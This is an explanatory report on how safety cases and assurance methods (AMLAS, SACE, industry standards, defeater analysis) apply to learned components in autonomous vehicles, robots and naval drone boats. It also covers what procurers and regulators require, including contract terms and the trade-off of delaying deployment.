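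Small doubts about the smaller claims combine into a larger doubt about the main claim. If the main claim needs five smaller claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each with independent doubts, the reviewer can be only about 77% sure that all five are true. To be 95% sure of the main claim, the reviewer would need to be about 99% sure of each smaller one.

### AMLAS: a case for the learned component

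Researchers at the University of York first issued their method for assuring learned components in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Engineers work through its six stages while they develop the network. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues explain the method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), using the example of a network that detects stop signs in video.

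Stage 1 sets the scope. The engineers decide how many missed stop signs would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver, and work out from this how reliably the network must detect each one. The car gets many chances, because the network sees the same sign in frame after frame. The result is three requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres.
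- It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

With a half-second delay and the wet-road braking of 3 m/s² used earlier, 80 metres is enough to stop from about 74 km/h. The 95% figure is less clear, because if testers pool the frames from many signs, a network that detects 19 signs perfectly and never detects the twentieth also scores 95%. The 1% limit would allow a false sign every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, so the decision-making software has to filter out false detections. Requiring three detections in a row would reduce this to one false stop in about nine hours, but only if the errors were independent, and an advertising board that resembles a stop sign could fool the network in every frame.

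In Stage 2, engineers translate these requirements into terms that suit machine learning. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false signs and errors of position, and require at least 0.90. They also say that one number can rarely define safe performance, so the engineers must show that a system scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements. Under the "4+1" principles, engineers should preserve the intent of a requirement at this step.

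The network must also maintain its score as conditions vary. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the network detects at least 95% of signs in one combination takes 59 images without a miss, so covering every combination would take about 102,000 images. A supplier will probably not test them all, and the safety case should explain which combinations the supplier left out and why.

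In stage 3 the engineers prepare the data, which must be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between kinds of example, and complete. They keep separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. In stage 4 they train the network, in stage 5 they verify it on inputs that were not in the training data, and in stage 6 they check that it still meets the requirements inside the real machine. If they get a bad result at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

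*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole AMLAS process to a network that triggers emergency braking for pedestrians. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of documentation, and procurers can read this paper to see what a complete case for one component looks like. But every AMLAS case assumes that the right safety requirements for the machine have already been identified. If nobody thought of police officers directing traffic, even a perfect case for the stop-sign network would not reveal the omission.

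### SACE: a case for the machine in its surroundings

York's second method starts with the whole machine. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out its eight stages. The table applies them to an invented example, a driverless tractor that moves containers around a port.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Port tractor |
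|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the machine decides for itself, where it works and what it will meet there | Works between quay and yard, among lorries and dockers |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examine its interactions and decisions for ways they could cause harm | Passes a parked lorry as the driver climbs down |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Set limits on its behaviour that prevent the harm | Passes parked vehicles at no more than 10 km/h |
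| 4. Safety requirements | Turn the limits into requirements for each subsystem | Detects a person at least 3 metres ahead, since stopping takes 2.7 |
| 5. Design | Choose a design and justify it | Adds a laser scanner that can stop the tractor by itself |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Find failures that the design could introduce and reduce their effects | Salt spray covers the camera and the scanner together |
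| 7. Operation outside the context | Show that the machine recognises the limits of its context and stays safe beyond them | Notices thick fog and parks clear of the lanes |
| 8. Verification | Choose, justify and carry out the tests and analyses | Runs trials with dummies beside parked lorries |

AMLAS applies from the fourth row onward, because it has to start from a requirement like "detect a person at least 3 metres ahead".

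Stage 7 addresses the weakness behind the flood recall, in which Waymo's car detected the water but kept going. A good safety case would need separate evidence that the system detects the limit and that it responds safely.

The SACE diagrams also mark where a claim needs its own argument for confidence. One such place is the list of hazardous scenarios. The engineers must show that the tractor handles every scenario on the list and also argue that the list includes enough scenarios.

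The main claim in SACE is that the machine will be "sufficiently safe" for its entire operational life, but the method covers only work done before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues also leave out the extra risks of several machines working together, which would matter if forty tractors shared one crossing. They assume that someone else has defined "sufficiently safe", a task they describe as extremely challenging. A procurer should ask the supplier how that level was set and by whom.

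### The standards

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover much of the same ground. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations and search for the unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI components in road vehicles, including their data and safety requirements. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

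UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product and requires a safety case. It lists subjects the case has to address but sets no crash rate or test score that every product must reach. This makes sense for a standard that covers very different machines, but it means two products can both conform and offer very different levels of safety. A buyer who is told that a machine conforms still needs to read its safety case.

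Such guidance is fairly new. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published a set of objectives for autonomous systems after trying them on several projects. It acknowledged that the objectives had more support from theory than from practice and were not yet "proven through use".

### A detector that passes 99.5% of its tests

A safety case can fail even when the evidence for its most prominent number is good. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a detector has a target of 98% and passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. However, a check of 1,000 labels finds three errors, and only the supplier's word supports the claim that the test data represent real use. Adjusting for these weaknesses lowers the estimate to 98.76% and puts its lower bound below the target.

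Neither the size of the test nor wrong labels can explain the shortfall. With 40,000 independent tests, chance alone would move the result by less than 0.1 percentage points. If three labels in 1,000 were wrong throughout the test set, and every wrong label hid a failure, there would be 120 more failures and the score would be 99.2%. At the highest error rate consistent with the label check, about 0.9%, the score would still be 98.6%.

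How well the test data represents real use matters much more. Suppose 5% of the scenes in real use are of a kind missing from the test set, such as people in reflective clothing at night. If the detector failed in a quarter of those scenes and scored 99.2% everywhere else, its overall score would drop below 98%. The 40,000 results could not rule this out because they include no such scenes.

A reviewer should therefore ask for a new test set, collected at the place of use by someone other than the supplier. It doesn't have to be large. If the true success rate there is 98.76%, about 2,400 independent and correctly labelled examples would give a 90% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate exceeds 98%.

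The reviewer should also ask whether the 40,000 tests were independent. If they were video frames from 400 encounters, and all 200 failures came from two encounters that the detector missed completely, the sample is effectively 400 encounters with two failures. The success rate is still 99.5%, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 98.2%, barely above the target. The supplier should also break down the results by weather and lighting, and explain why 98% is safe enough for the vehicle.

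One way to do this kind of adjustment is subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses it for a network that detects cones. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

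The network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. This uncertainty depends only on the number of tests, so the paper increases it to account for doubts about the data.

How much uncertainty to add is a matter of judgement, and it can decide the outcome. Suppose a reviewer of the 99.5% detector counts the uncertain part as a 50% chance of success. Adding 1% uncertainty gives an estimate of 99.0%, which passes, but adding 5% gives 97.0%, which fails. The result changes from pass to fail at about 3%. If a supplier reports only the final figure, reviewers cannot see how much uncertainty was added.

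### Attacking the argument

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a machine is safe, so they can easily collect only evidence that supports that conclusion. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, treats looking for flaws in the argument as just as essential as looking for hazards in the machine. It calls these flaws defeaters.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which a person detector missed one person in ten in heavy rain. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the lack of any check that the test images resemble the site where the detector will operate. Undercutting defeaters are easier to miss because nothing has visibly gone wrong. *Assurance 2.0* gives an example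 of one, in which engineers had evaluated the test oracle (the means of judging whether a result is correct) against an earlier version of the system.

The manifesto also asks authors to consider how well their evidence would support the opposite claim. Suppose a reviewer thinks the detector is equally likely to reach 98% in real use or fall short. A detector that reaches 98% would pass the supplier's test 95% of the time, but one that falls short might still pass 90% of the time, because the test lacks the difficult scenes. A pass then raises the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 51%. If a detector that falls short would pass an independent test just 10% of the time, a pass on that test would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 90%.

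*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under the Assurance 2.0 approach, a safety case remains incomplete until engineers have either dismissed each defeater they find or accepted it as a residual doubt. Engineers can satisfy this rule by dismissing doubts too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a record for each defeater that gives its likely impact, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it. For a buyer, the list of dismissed doubts may be the most useful part of a case, and an empty list probably means that the engineers didn't search thoroughly.

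Waymo arranges its safety case as a table instead of a diagram. A table makes it easy to check each claim against its evidence, but harder to see how one weak claim affects the others. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company decides whether new software is ready. Engineers run each candidate release through simulated scenarios for the intended ODD, add up the collisions and serious injuries, and compare the totals with criteria they set beforehand. A separate analysis records how the new ODD differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new. A city that is about to receive the service should ask to see this analysis.

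Setting criteria in advance prevents a company from adjusting the pass mark to suit the result. But this test would not stop a release that drives past stopped school buses without hitting anyone. The August 2025 release that caused that behaviour had passed Waymo's internal review. A procurer should ask how many candidate releases have failed and why, since criteria that never reject a release provide little assurance.

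### Keeping a case valid through updates

A safety case describes one version of a machine in one set of surroundings, and both can change. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring the cars after deployment to check whether they still meet the measures used to approve them. Lee and colleagues add that an AI product often relies on a model that another company maintains and can change without the product owner's control. If a robot is built on such a model, a change to the model could invalidate part of the robot's safety case.

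Engineers link a dynamic safety case to live data so that they can see which claims a change affects. In a design proposed by the researchers who modelled the nuclear inspection robot, each claim that depends on an assumption about the surroundings has a monitor. If the monitor detects a violation, or confidence in the claim falls below a set level such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened. After an update, an analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and the engineers decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and its importance for safety.

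This would be a big improvement on present practice. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that maintaining safety cases was mostly manual, costly and prone to error. However, they have built only the part of their system that works before deployment. In that part, the safety case updates automatically with results from only one of their two verification tools.

The method also depends on engineers linking each claim to everything that could affect it. Suppose a case had linked the claim "the car waits for stopped school buses" to the rule about school buses but not to the software that predicts other road users' movements. When Waymo changed the prediction software, the analysis would have marked the claim as still valid. A single end-to-end network raises the opposite problem, because the analysis should mark almost every claim as uncertain after any retraining. Engineers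 can recheck some of those claims by rerunning simulations automatically, but they can't repeat a year of driving each time.

Monitoring also can't lead to a claim being reopened when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, unless another sensor or a later review finds the error.

### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single network that takes in camera images and written instructions and produces both driving commands and explanations in words. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake or turn around, and the car has to refuse if this would be dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one of these systems, SimLingo, which drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator.

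They began with the car industry's usual hazard analysis, which considers how each function could fail in each situation and how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They listed five functions and nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. That analysis covers only what could go wrong, so they added "safe events", in which the car should obey. They then wrote two reusable patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

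Their main finding was that whether an instruction is safe depends heavily on the situation. "Reverse" is fine in an empty car park but can be fatal with a child behind the car. Engineers therefore can't rely on a list of forbidden words. The network has to judge the scene, so the claim that it rejects dangerous instructions depends on the learned perception and judgement that were already hard to assure.

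The case is more useful as a structure than as evidence that SimLingo is safe. Its main claim, that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use", applies only in the simulator, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Real pedestrians don't move randomly, and drivers react to one another. Yu and colleagues also argue that the car should accept safe instructions partly because it would otherwise collect too many of the simulator's penalty points. On a real road, it should accept them because ignoring a reasonable instruction can leave its passengers stranded somewhere dangerous.

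Their procedure also shows how confirmation bias can enter a safety case. Engineers break the main claim into small ones and search the system's documents for suitable evidence for each, but no step has them look for evidence against a claim. Yu and colleagues say the small claims can help reveal missing safety requirements. They plan to cover ambiguous and hostile instructions, conflicting perceptions and uncertainty, which are the conditions in which a passenger would most need the car to refuse.

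### Do safety cases make machines safer?

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), which reports interviews with nine practitioners, lists some published criticisms of safety cases in general: too little guidance on building a good argument, confirmation bias, dependence on a strong regulator and poor treatment of uncertainty. The York guidance defines a safety case as "compelling", which may encourage authors to persuade instead of investigate.

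A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, finished about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious design flaws that a careful case should have revealed. The safety case did more harm than good, because it gave people a reason to stop looking for such flaws.

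The developer usually writes the safety case or pays someone to do it. Nobody else knows the machine as well, but the developer also wants to sell it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes the criticism that safety cases create a false sense of assurance because they are so difficult to write and review well. A reviewer paid by the buyer or a regulator, with access to the evidence and the right to order new tests, would reduce this conflict of interest. In the detector example, such a reviewer could collect the 2,400 images rather than rely on the supplier's document.

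The hardest objection to answer is that little evidence shows safety cases reduce accidents. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, practitioners mostly consider them effective and they are recognised best practice in Britain, but practitioners who have spent years writing them are not neutral judges. Accident statistics may never settle the question. If an industry had two serious accidents a year and safety cases halved that number, ten years of data would give only about an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck, even if nothing else had changed.

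Researchers could test the review process much sooner by planting known flaws in a realistic safety case, such as test results from an old software version or an assumption that is false at the buyer's site, and measuring how many of the flaws experienced reviewers find. They could then compare reviewers who had to search for defeaters with reviewers who just read the case. The experiment would show how much a buyer should rely on a reviewer's approval, but it wouldn't show that safety cases prevent accidents.

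## What procurers and regulators require before deployment

Procurers and regulators have to decide how much evidence is enough for a given system before researchers have established how well safety cases work. Many have published their rules, which show what experienced buyers insist on, what they leave to judgement and what they accept without checking.

### British defence

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, covers AI across the armed forces, from personnel software to autonomous vehicles. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

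Most of the testing is compulsory. Project teams must test the AI throughout its operational design domain (ODD), including the boundaries, and show that it behaves safely on inputs from outside it. After retraining a network, they must test its old behaviours as well as the new ones, because a network can lose one ability while learning another. If they buy a civilian machine, they must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and test whether its performance drops. Retesting old behaviours might have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, but only if the tests had included a stopped school bus.

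Teams must document where the training data came from, but the policy states only that contracts "should consider" access to the supplier's data, algorithms and models over the machine's life. A team could therefore follow the policy, sign a contract without that access, and later be unable to investigate a failed retest.

The ministry asks for a level of confidence that matches how much people will rely on the system, rather than setting a pass mark. Where AI replaces a person or an older machine, the team may argue that the risk is no greater than before. If human-driven tractors at a naval base injure someone once in 200,000 hours, showing with 95% confidence that driverless tractors are no worse would take 600,000 hours without an injury. Ten tractors running day and night would need nearly seven years to reach that total. A team that wants to deploy sooner has to rely on other evidence,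 such as proofs, simulations and near misses.

Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. A critical risk goes to one of the ministry's top officials or, exceptionally, to ministers, while a minor one can stay within a single part of the organisation. But the ministry bases the level on residual risk, which assumes that the safeguards work as intended. A supplier's claim about a safeguard can therefore reduce the scrutiny that should test that claim. Suppose a tractor without a guard would injure someone once a month, and the supplier claims that its guard prevents 999 injuries in 1,000. The team would rate the risk as one injury in 83 years, and fairly junior people might approve it. If the guard prevented only 90% of injuries, there would be one every ten months.

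JSP 936 bars teams from adopting AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. However, its cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams to understand the risk and plan how to comply if they cannot do so yet.

### Who is responsible for the machine's decisions

After the Nimrod review, the UK Ministry of Defence built its risk management around duty holders, named people who are responsible for risks to life. Equipment authorities certify that a machine is safe to operate, and training authorities make sure crews operate it safely. Civilian driving is divided the same way, with an MOT certificate for the car and a licence for the driver.

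*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a Royal Navy and Cranfield University study by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, concludes that dividing assurance between training authorities and equipment authorities is not fit for AI-based autonomous systems. A learned controller makes decisions that a trained person used to make. Training authorities don't have the data scientists to check what it learned from, and equipment authorities can't assess its decisions with their usual software certification, so neither covers the controller, the most important part of the machine.

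One proposal adds a third judgement, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". The system would first receive interim accreditation for a particular environment, then full accreditation after extensive satisfactory service. This is sensible, but the proposal doesn't specify how much service is enough. If a duty holder wanted fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, ten vessels would each need to run for 3,000 hours without one, and new software would restart the count.

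The findings are preliminary. They come from doctoral research that includes twenty interviews with people in the ministry and industry, and the proposed model was still being validated. Most of the interviewees confused automated systems with autonomous ones, which matters when they decide what evidence to ask for. A tester can try all four possible inputs to an automated fire alarm with one heat sensor and one smoke sensor, each either on or off, but a learned controller with a camera has far too many inputs to test them all. Spayne and colleagues also want buyers to ask whether a job needs autonomy, and consider it unviable for now to buy autonomous systems by default.

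### The US Navy's drone boats

Written American policy on autonomous weapons is stricter about updates. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires realistic testing of these weapons and further tests after changes, to check that critical safety features still work. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as a drone boat that carries only sensors.

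Applying the rules also takes people. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's independent operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier size. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in the Navy's testing of new vessels. According to *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels* (Collins, 2026), the Navy did not involve fleet organisations in planning the tests and rejected the GAO's recommendation to include them.

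Two accidents in California in 2025 show why the users matter. In April the Navy unit buying drone boats publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controls boats made by BlackSea Technologies. On 23 June one of these boats suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. He declined medical attention. AI Incident Database's *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command* places the accident in a harbour marina. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a blog post that quotes a longer account, reports that someone on the dock had accidentally switched off the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. The captain could not take control of the drone boat.

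Reuters reported the second accident, which happened during a test in July. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two competing makers, BlackSea and Saronic. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

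The July test was useful because it exposed a dangerous failure before the boats went to war. The April demonstration had shown that the software could control the boats, but gave little evidence of what would happen if a boat stalled or received the wrong command. The June accident happened before the boat was supposed to be operating by itself, so testers who looked only at its behaviour at sea would have missed the problem. A towing crew might well have asked how to stop the boat.

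The Navy could easily have tested the crew's ability to stop a boat by tying one to the dock and sending it the wrong command. JSP 936 would require a test like this, because a boat under tow in a harbour is outside the conditions in which it is meant to operate autonomously.

Several companies' products also had to work together. A boat and its software can each pass their own supplier's tests and still fail when connected, so the buyer needs one party to be responsible for the combination. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a learned controller played any part. The reported faults concern commands and communications, and a better neural network would not have fixed the lock.

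The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause put pressure on L3Harris, which said it stood behind its product. The Pentagon didn't comment on the cause of the accidents.

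### Roads, aviation and nuclear sites

Civil regulators differ in who checks the evidence and when. The table sets their approaches beside that of British defence.

| Sector | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Threshold | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK roads, under the 2024 Act | Company seeking authorisation | Transport ministers and their agencies | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | The vehicle must still qualify, and ministers can suspend authorisation |
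| US roads, under current federal law | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with NHTSA able to act on defects | Federal vehicle standards and no unreasonable safety risk | No general federal approval |
| European aviation | Company seeking design approval | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Stricter for more severe failures | Major design changes need approval |
| UK nuclear sites | Site operator | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | The operator must justify changes according to their importance for safety |
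| UK defence | Project team and suppliers | Duty holders and approval chain | Confidence that matches the reliance placed on the system | Tests of old and new behaviours |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that roads become safer overall. The first aim sets a higher standard than the average-driver benchmark behind most published crash comparisons. If careful and competent drivers had 1.9 injury crashes per million miles and average drivers had 3.8, a vehicle with 3 would make the roads safer when it replaced an average driver, but it would not meet the first aim.

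Ministers will find this standard hard to check because nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers. A car could still meet the standard by a wide margin. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be well below 1.9, though its figures come from American streets. For a car closer to the standard, assessors will have to compare its behaviour in particular situations with what a careful driver would do. The Act also makes the authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame.

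American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags rather than driving decisions. NHTSA normally intervenes after a defect appears, while states such as California issue their own permits. The SELF DRIVE bill, introduced in Congress in 2026, would require makers of automated vehicles to prepare a safety case. This would be an improvement if NHTSA had the staff to examine and challenge the cases before the cars went on sale, but cases read only after a crash would mostly help investigators.

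**Aviation.** EASA approves aircraft designs before they enter service and is cautiously extending that system to machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper defines three levels of application, in which Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act with much greater independence. The detailed guidance covers only the first two levels, and only networks whose parameters stay fixed after approval. It defers guidance on networks trained by reward, like the one that learned to drive the Renault.

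EASA asks applicants for "learning assurance", which means evidence that they managed the data and training properly and that the network performs as required on data it has not seen. This resembles the York method for learned components. EASA's concept paper does not cover the hardest cases, such as a passenger aircraft flown by a learned controller with nobody supervising it, and EASA does not yet offer a route to approve them.

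British nuclear operators write their own safety cases, and the regulator decides whether the argument is good enough. There is no separate acceptance threshold for neural networks. In its 2026 report for the regulator, Adelard considers uses such as robots that clean up old sites and vehicles that move nuclear material. It advises assessing the whole system before concentrating on the AI component. This approach allows for a simpler backup, like the one at Sizewell B.

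Adelard's report assumes that training ends before deployment. If a system kept learning in use, its operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which the report considers infeasible in most cases. The report also notes that many proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where people may find it easier to verify the output. An engineer has time to notice a wrong maintenance prediction, but may not have time to notice an error by a robot carrying nuclear material.

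### What the supplier knows and the buyer doesn't

In all these systems, the developer produces most of the evidence. The developer holds the training data, the logs and the record of failed tests, and chooses what to show. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a controller, all exactly at the unacceptable failure rate, and runs a 95% confidence test on each. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A buyer who sees only the passing test will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

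The supplier may also lack information about its own system. CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of buying AI from industry for national security (CETaS, 2024). A robot maker, for example, might use another company's general-purpose model without seeing its training data. JSP 936 requires suppliers to argue convincingly that third-party software has not undermined confidence in the product, but it doesn't give the buyer a way to check the argument.

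Suppliers also have legitimate trade secrets. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that the supplier, manufacturer and operator build one assurance case together, and discusses hiding the inner part of a supplier's module to protect its intellectual property. This could work if the supplier clearly states the hidden part's assumptions and lets an independent assessor read it in confidence. Otherwise the buyer would have to take the supplier's word where evidence matters most.

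A contract can give the buyer information and remedies that general policy does not. Five kinds of term are particularly useful. However, most contracts are confidential, so there is little public evidence of how often buyers obtain these terms or how well they work.

| Contract term | What the buyer should obtain | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Logs, test data and results of failed tests, with access to the model if needed | The UK Ministry of Defence recommends access, but its standard terms do not cover training data or model weights |
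| Incident reporting | Failures and near misses at every customer's site | US rules require crash reports to NHTSA, but these usually leave out near misses |
| Retest after change | Notice of updates and a right to refuse them until tests finish | Compulsory as policy in UK defence, but not yet a standard contract term |
| Staged acceptance | Payment and wider use as evidence accumulates | The US Navy is asking some developers to deliver a working vessel first |
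| Liability | Compensation large enough to affect the supplier's decisions | Britain's 2024 Act makes the authorised company responsible for driving, but contract limits are rarely public |

**Data access.** *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the UK Ministry of Defence's standard conditions were written around patents, designs and technical documents. They do not cover the training data and model weights (the network's parameters) on which an AI system depends. The paper proposes new clauses, including one under which a neutral third party would hold copies in case the supplier fails or refuses access. A procurer should also ask for the results of every test run, to see how many versions the supplier tested to get one that passed.

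**Incident reporting.** If a supplier has 1,000 robots in use and a fault appears somewhere in the fleet once a week, a buyer with five of them will see it at its own site only about once in four years. Reports from other customers would reveal it much sooner. The contract needs to define an incident broadly enough to include a robot that swings too close to a worker without touching anyone.

**Retesting.** CSIS reports a warning from the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates too often for a full qualification each time. CSIS therefore proposes a quicker route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data within the same operational design domain (ODD), and a full one for changes to the design, the ODD or the risk. Routine updates can be hard to recognise, however, and the Waymo release behind the school-bus fault might have looked like one. It would be safer to require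 every update to pass a fixed set of critical tests and a fresh search for weaknesses, and to let the routine label reduce only the remaining work. CSIS also suggests that contracts could name in advance the signs that trigger retraining and the person who decides.

Procurers can accept a system in stages. A port ordering twenty driverless tractors, for example, could start with two, each with a supervisor, and require 3,000 hours without a dangerous error. This would take about two months and support a dangerous-error rate below one in 1,000 hours. Ten tractors could then run for another 30,000 hours without a dangerous error, which would take about four months and support a rate below one in 10,000. The port would pay for the rest only after that, and any significant update would send the tractors back a stage. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* describes a looser version in the US Navy's new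 "marketplace" for medium drone vessels, where developers must deliver a functioning product without research money up front. This protects the Navy from paying for a vessel that doesn't work, but a working vessel may still be unsafe, so the Navy also needs the evidence from the development that the company funded.

A cap on liability can remove a supplier's financial reason to do more testing. If a robot has a 1% chance each year of causing a £20 million loss, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £1 million, the expected annual loss is £10,000 for the supplier and £190,000 for the buyer. Extra testing that costs £50,000 a year and halves the risk would save the supplier only £5,000 a year, but would save the buyer £95,000. The buyer could pay for the tests or raise the cap, but a higher cap helps only if the supplier has the money or insurance to meet it.

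Both sides need experts to make these terms useful. CSIS cites a parliamentary finding that AI expertise had limited influence on the ministry's buying decisions. The ministry has introduced a three-month fast track for software and AI, compared with an average of six and a half years for awarding larger contracts. If a buyer did all its testing in those three months, with ten machines running day and night and no failures, the results would support a rate no better than about one failure in 7,300 hours. Evidence for a lower rate would have to come from the supplier's earlier work, which the buyer needs access and expertise to judge.

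### The cost of waiting

Strict requirements can also lead to deaths if they keep a safer machine out of service. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's fleet had about 55 fewer serious crashes than average drivers would have had. At 4 million miles a week, delaying a fleet like this by a year would mean about 42 more serious crashes if people drove the same miles instead. If half the robotaxi miles were empty and people did not need to replace them, there would be about 20 more. That is still serious harm, and the people injured would not know that the delay had caused it.

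In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND estimated that allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, partly because use on the road helps developers improve them. But it is hard to show that a car is 10% safer, given the test mileage that RAND itself had calculated this would take. A regulator relying on less evidence could easily approve a car that is actually 10% more dangerous than the average human driver.

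The effect of delaying full deployment depends on what the regulator already knows. Suppose a full fleet would prevent 40 serious crashes a year if it works as hoped and cause 40 extra if it doesn't. If there is a 90% chance that it works, full deployment prevents an expected 32 crashes in the first year, while a trial at a tenth of the size prevents about 3. If there is only a 25% chance, full deployment causes an expected 20 extra crashes and the trial causes 2. A long trial therefore makes much more sense for a company's first driverless service than for its expansion to a tenth city with similar roads. A city with snow or flooded underpasses should count as less familiar, however many cities the company already serves.

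The military case for speed depends on comparing the robot with the person it replaces. A robot that clears mines or disposes of bombs may take over extremely dangerous work, so it could fail often and still reduce the risk to life. But the comparison has to include the risk to everyone nearby, such as the captain of the support boat that capsized.

The US Navy is under strong political pressure to deploy drone boats quickly. *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (Williams, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would push the service towards a clear strategy, and *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports the first deployment of a medium drone vessel that October. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Military Times, 2026) quotes the GAO's warning that, without rapid action, the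 Navy "risks not meeting the fleet's urgent needs".

The GAO's explanation of the delays, however, gives little support for cutting safety testing. The agency blamed turnover among leaders, competition for money with crewed ships and aircraft, and requirements that the Navy fixed before it had developed the technology. The last of these delayed two large drone-vessel programmes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which concerns the US military, lists uncertainty about testing and assurance among the causes of slow adoption. A supplier who doesn't know what evidence the buyer will accept may do too much work, the wrong work or none.

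Spayne and colleagues describe assurance as thorough and expensive, and say that this has kept some systems from getting past the concept stage. Some of those systems may have been worth having, and others may have been too expensive to make safe, which is useful to learn before buying them. Buyers can publish their tests early and accept relevant evidence from other customers, which can reduce wasted spending without settling for a more dangerous machine.
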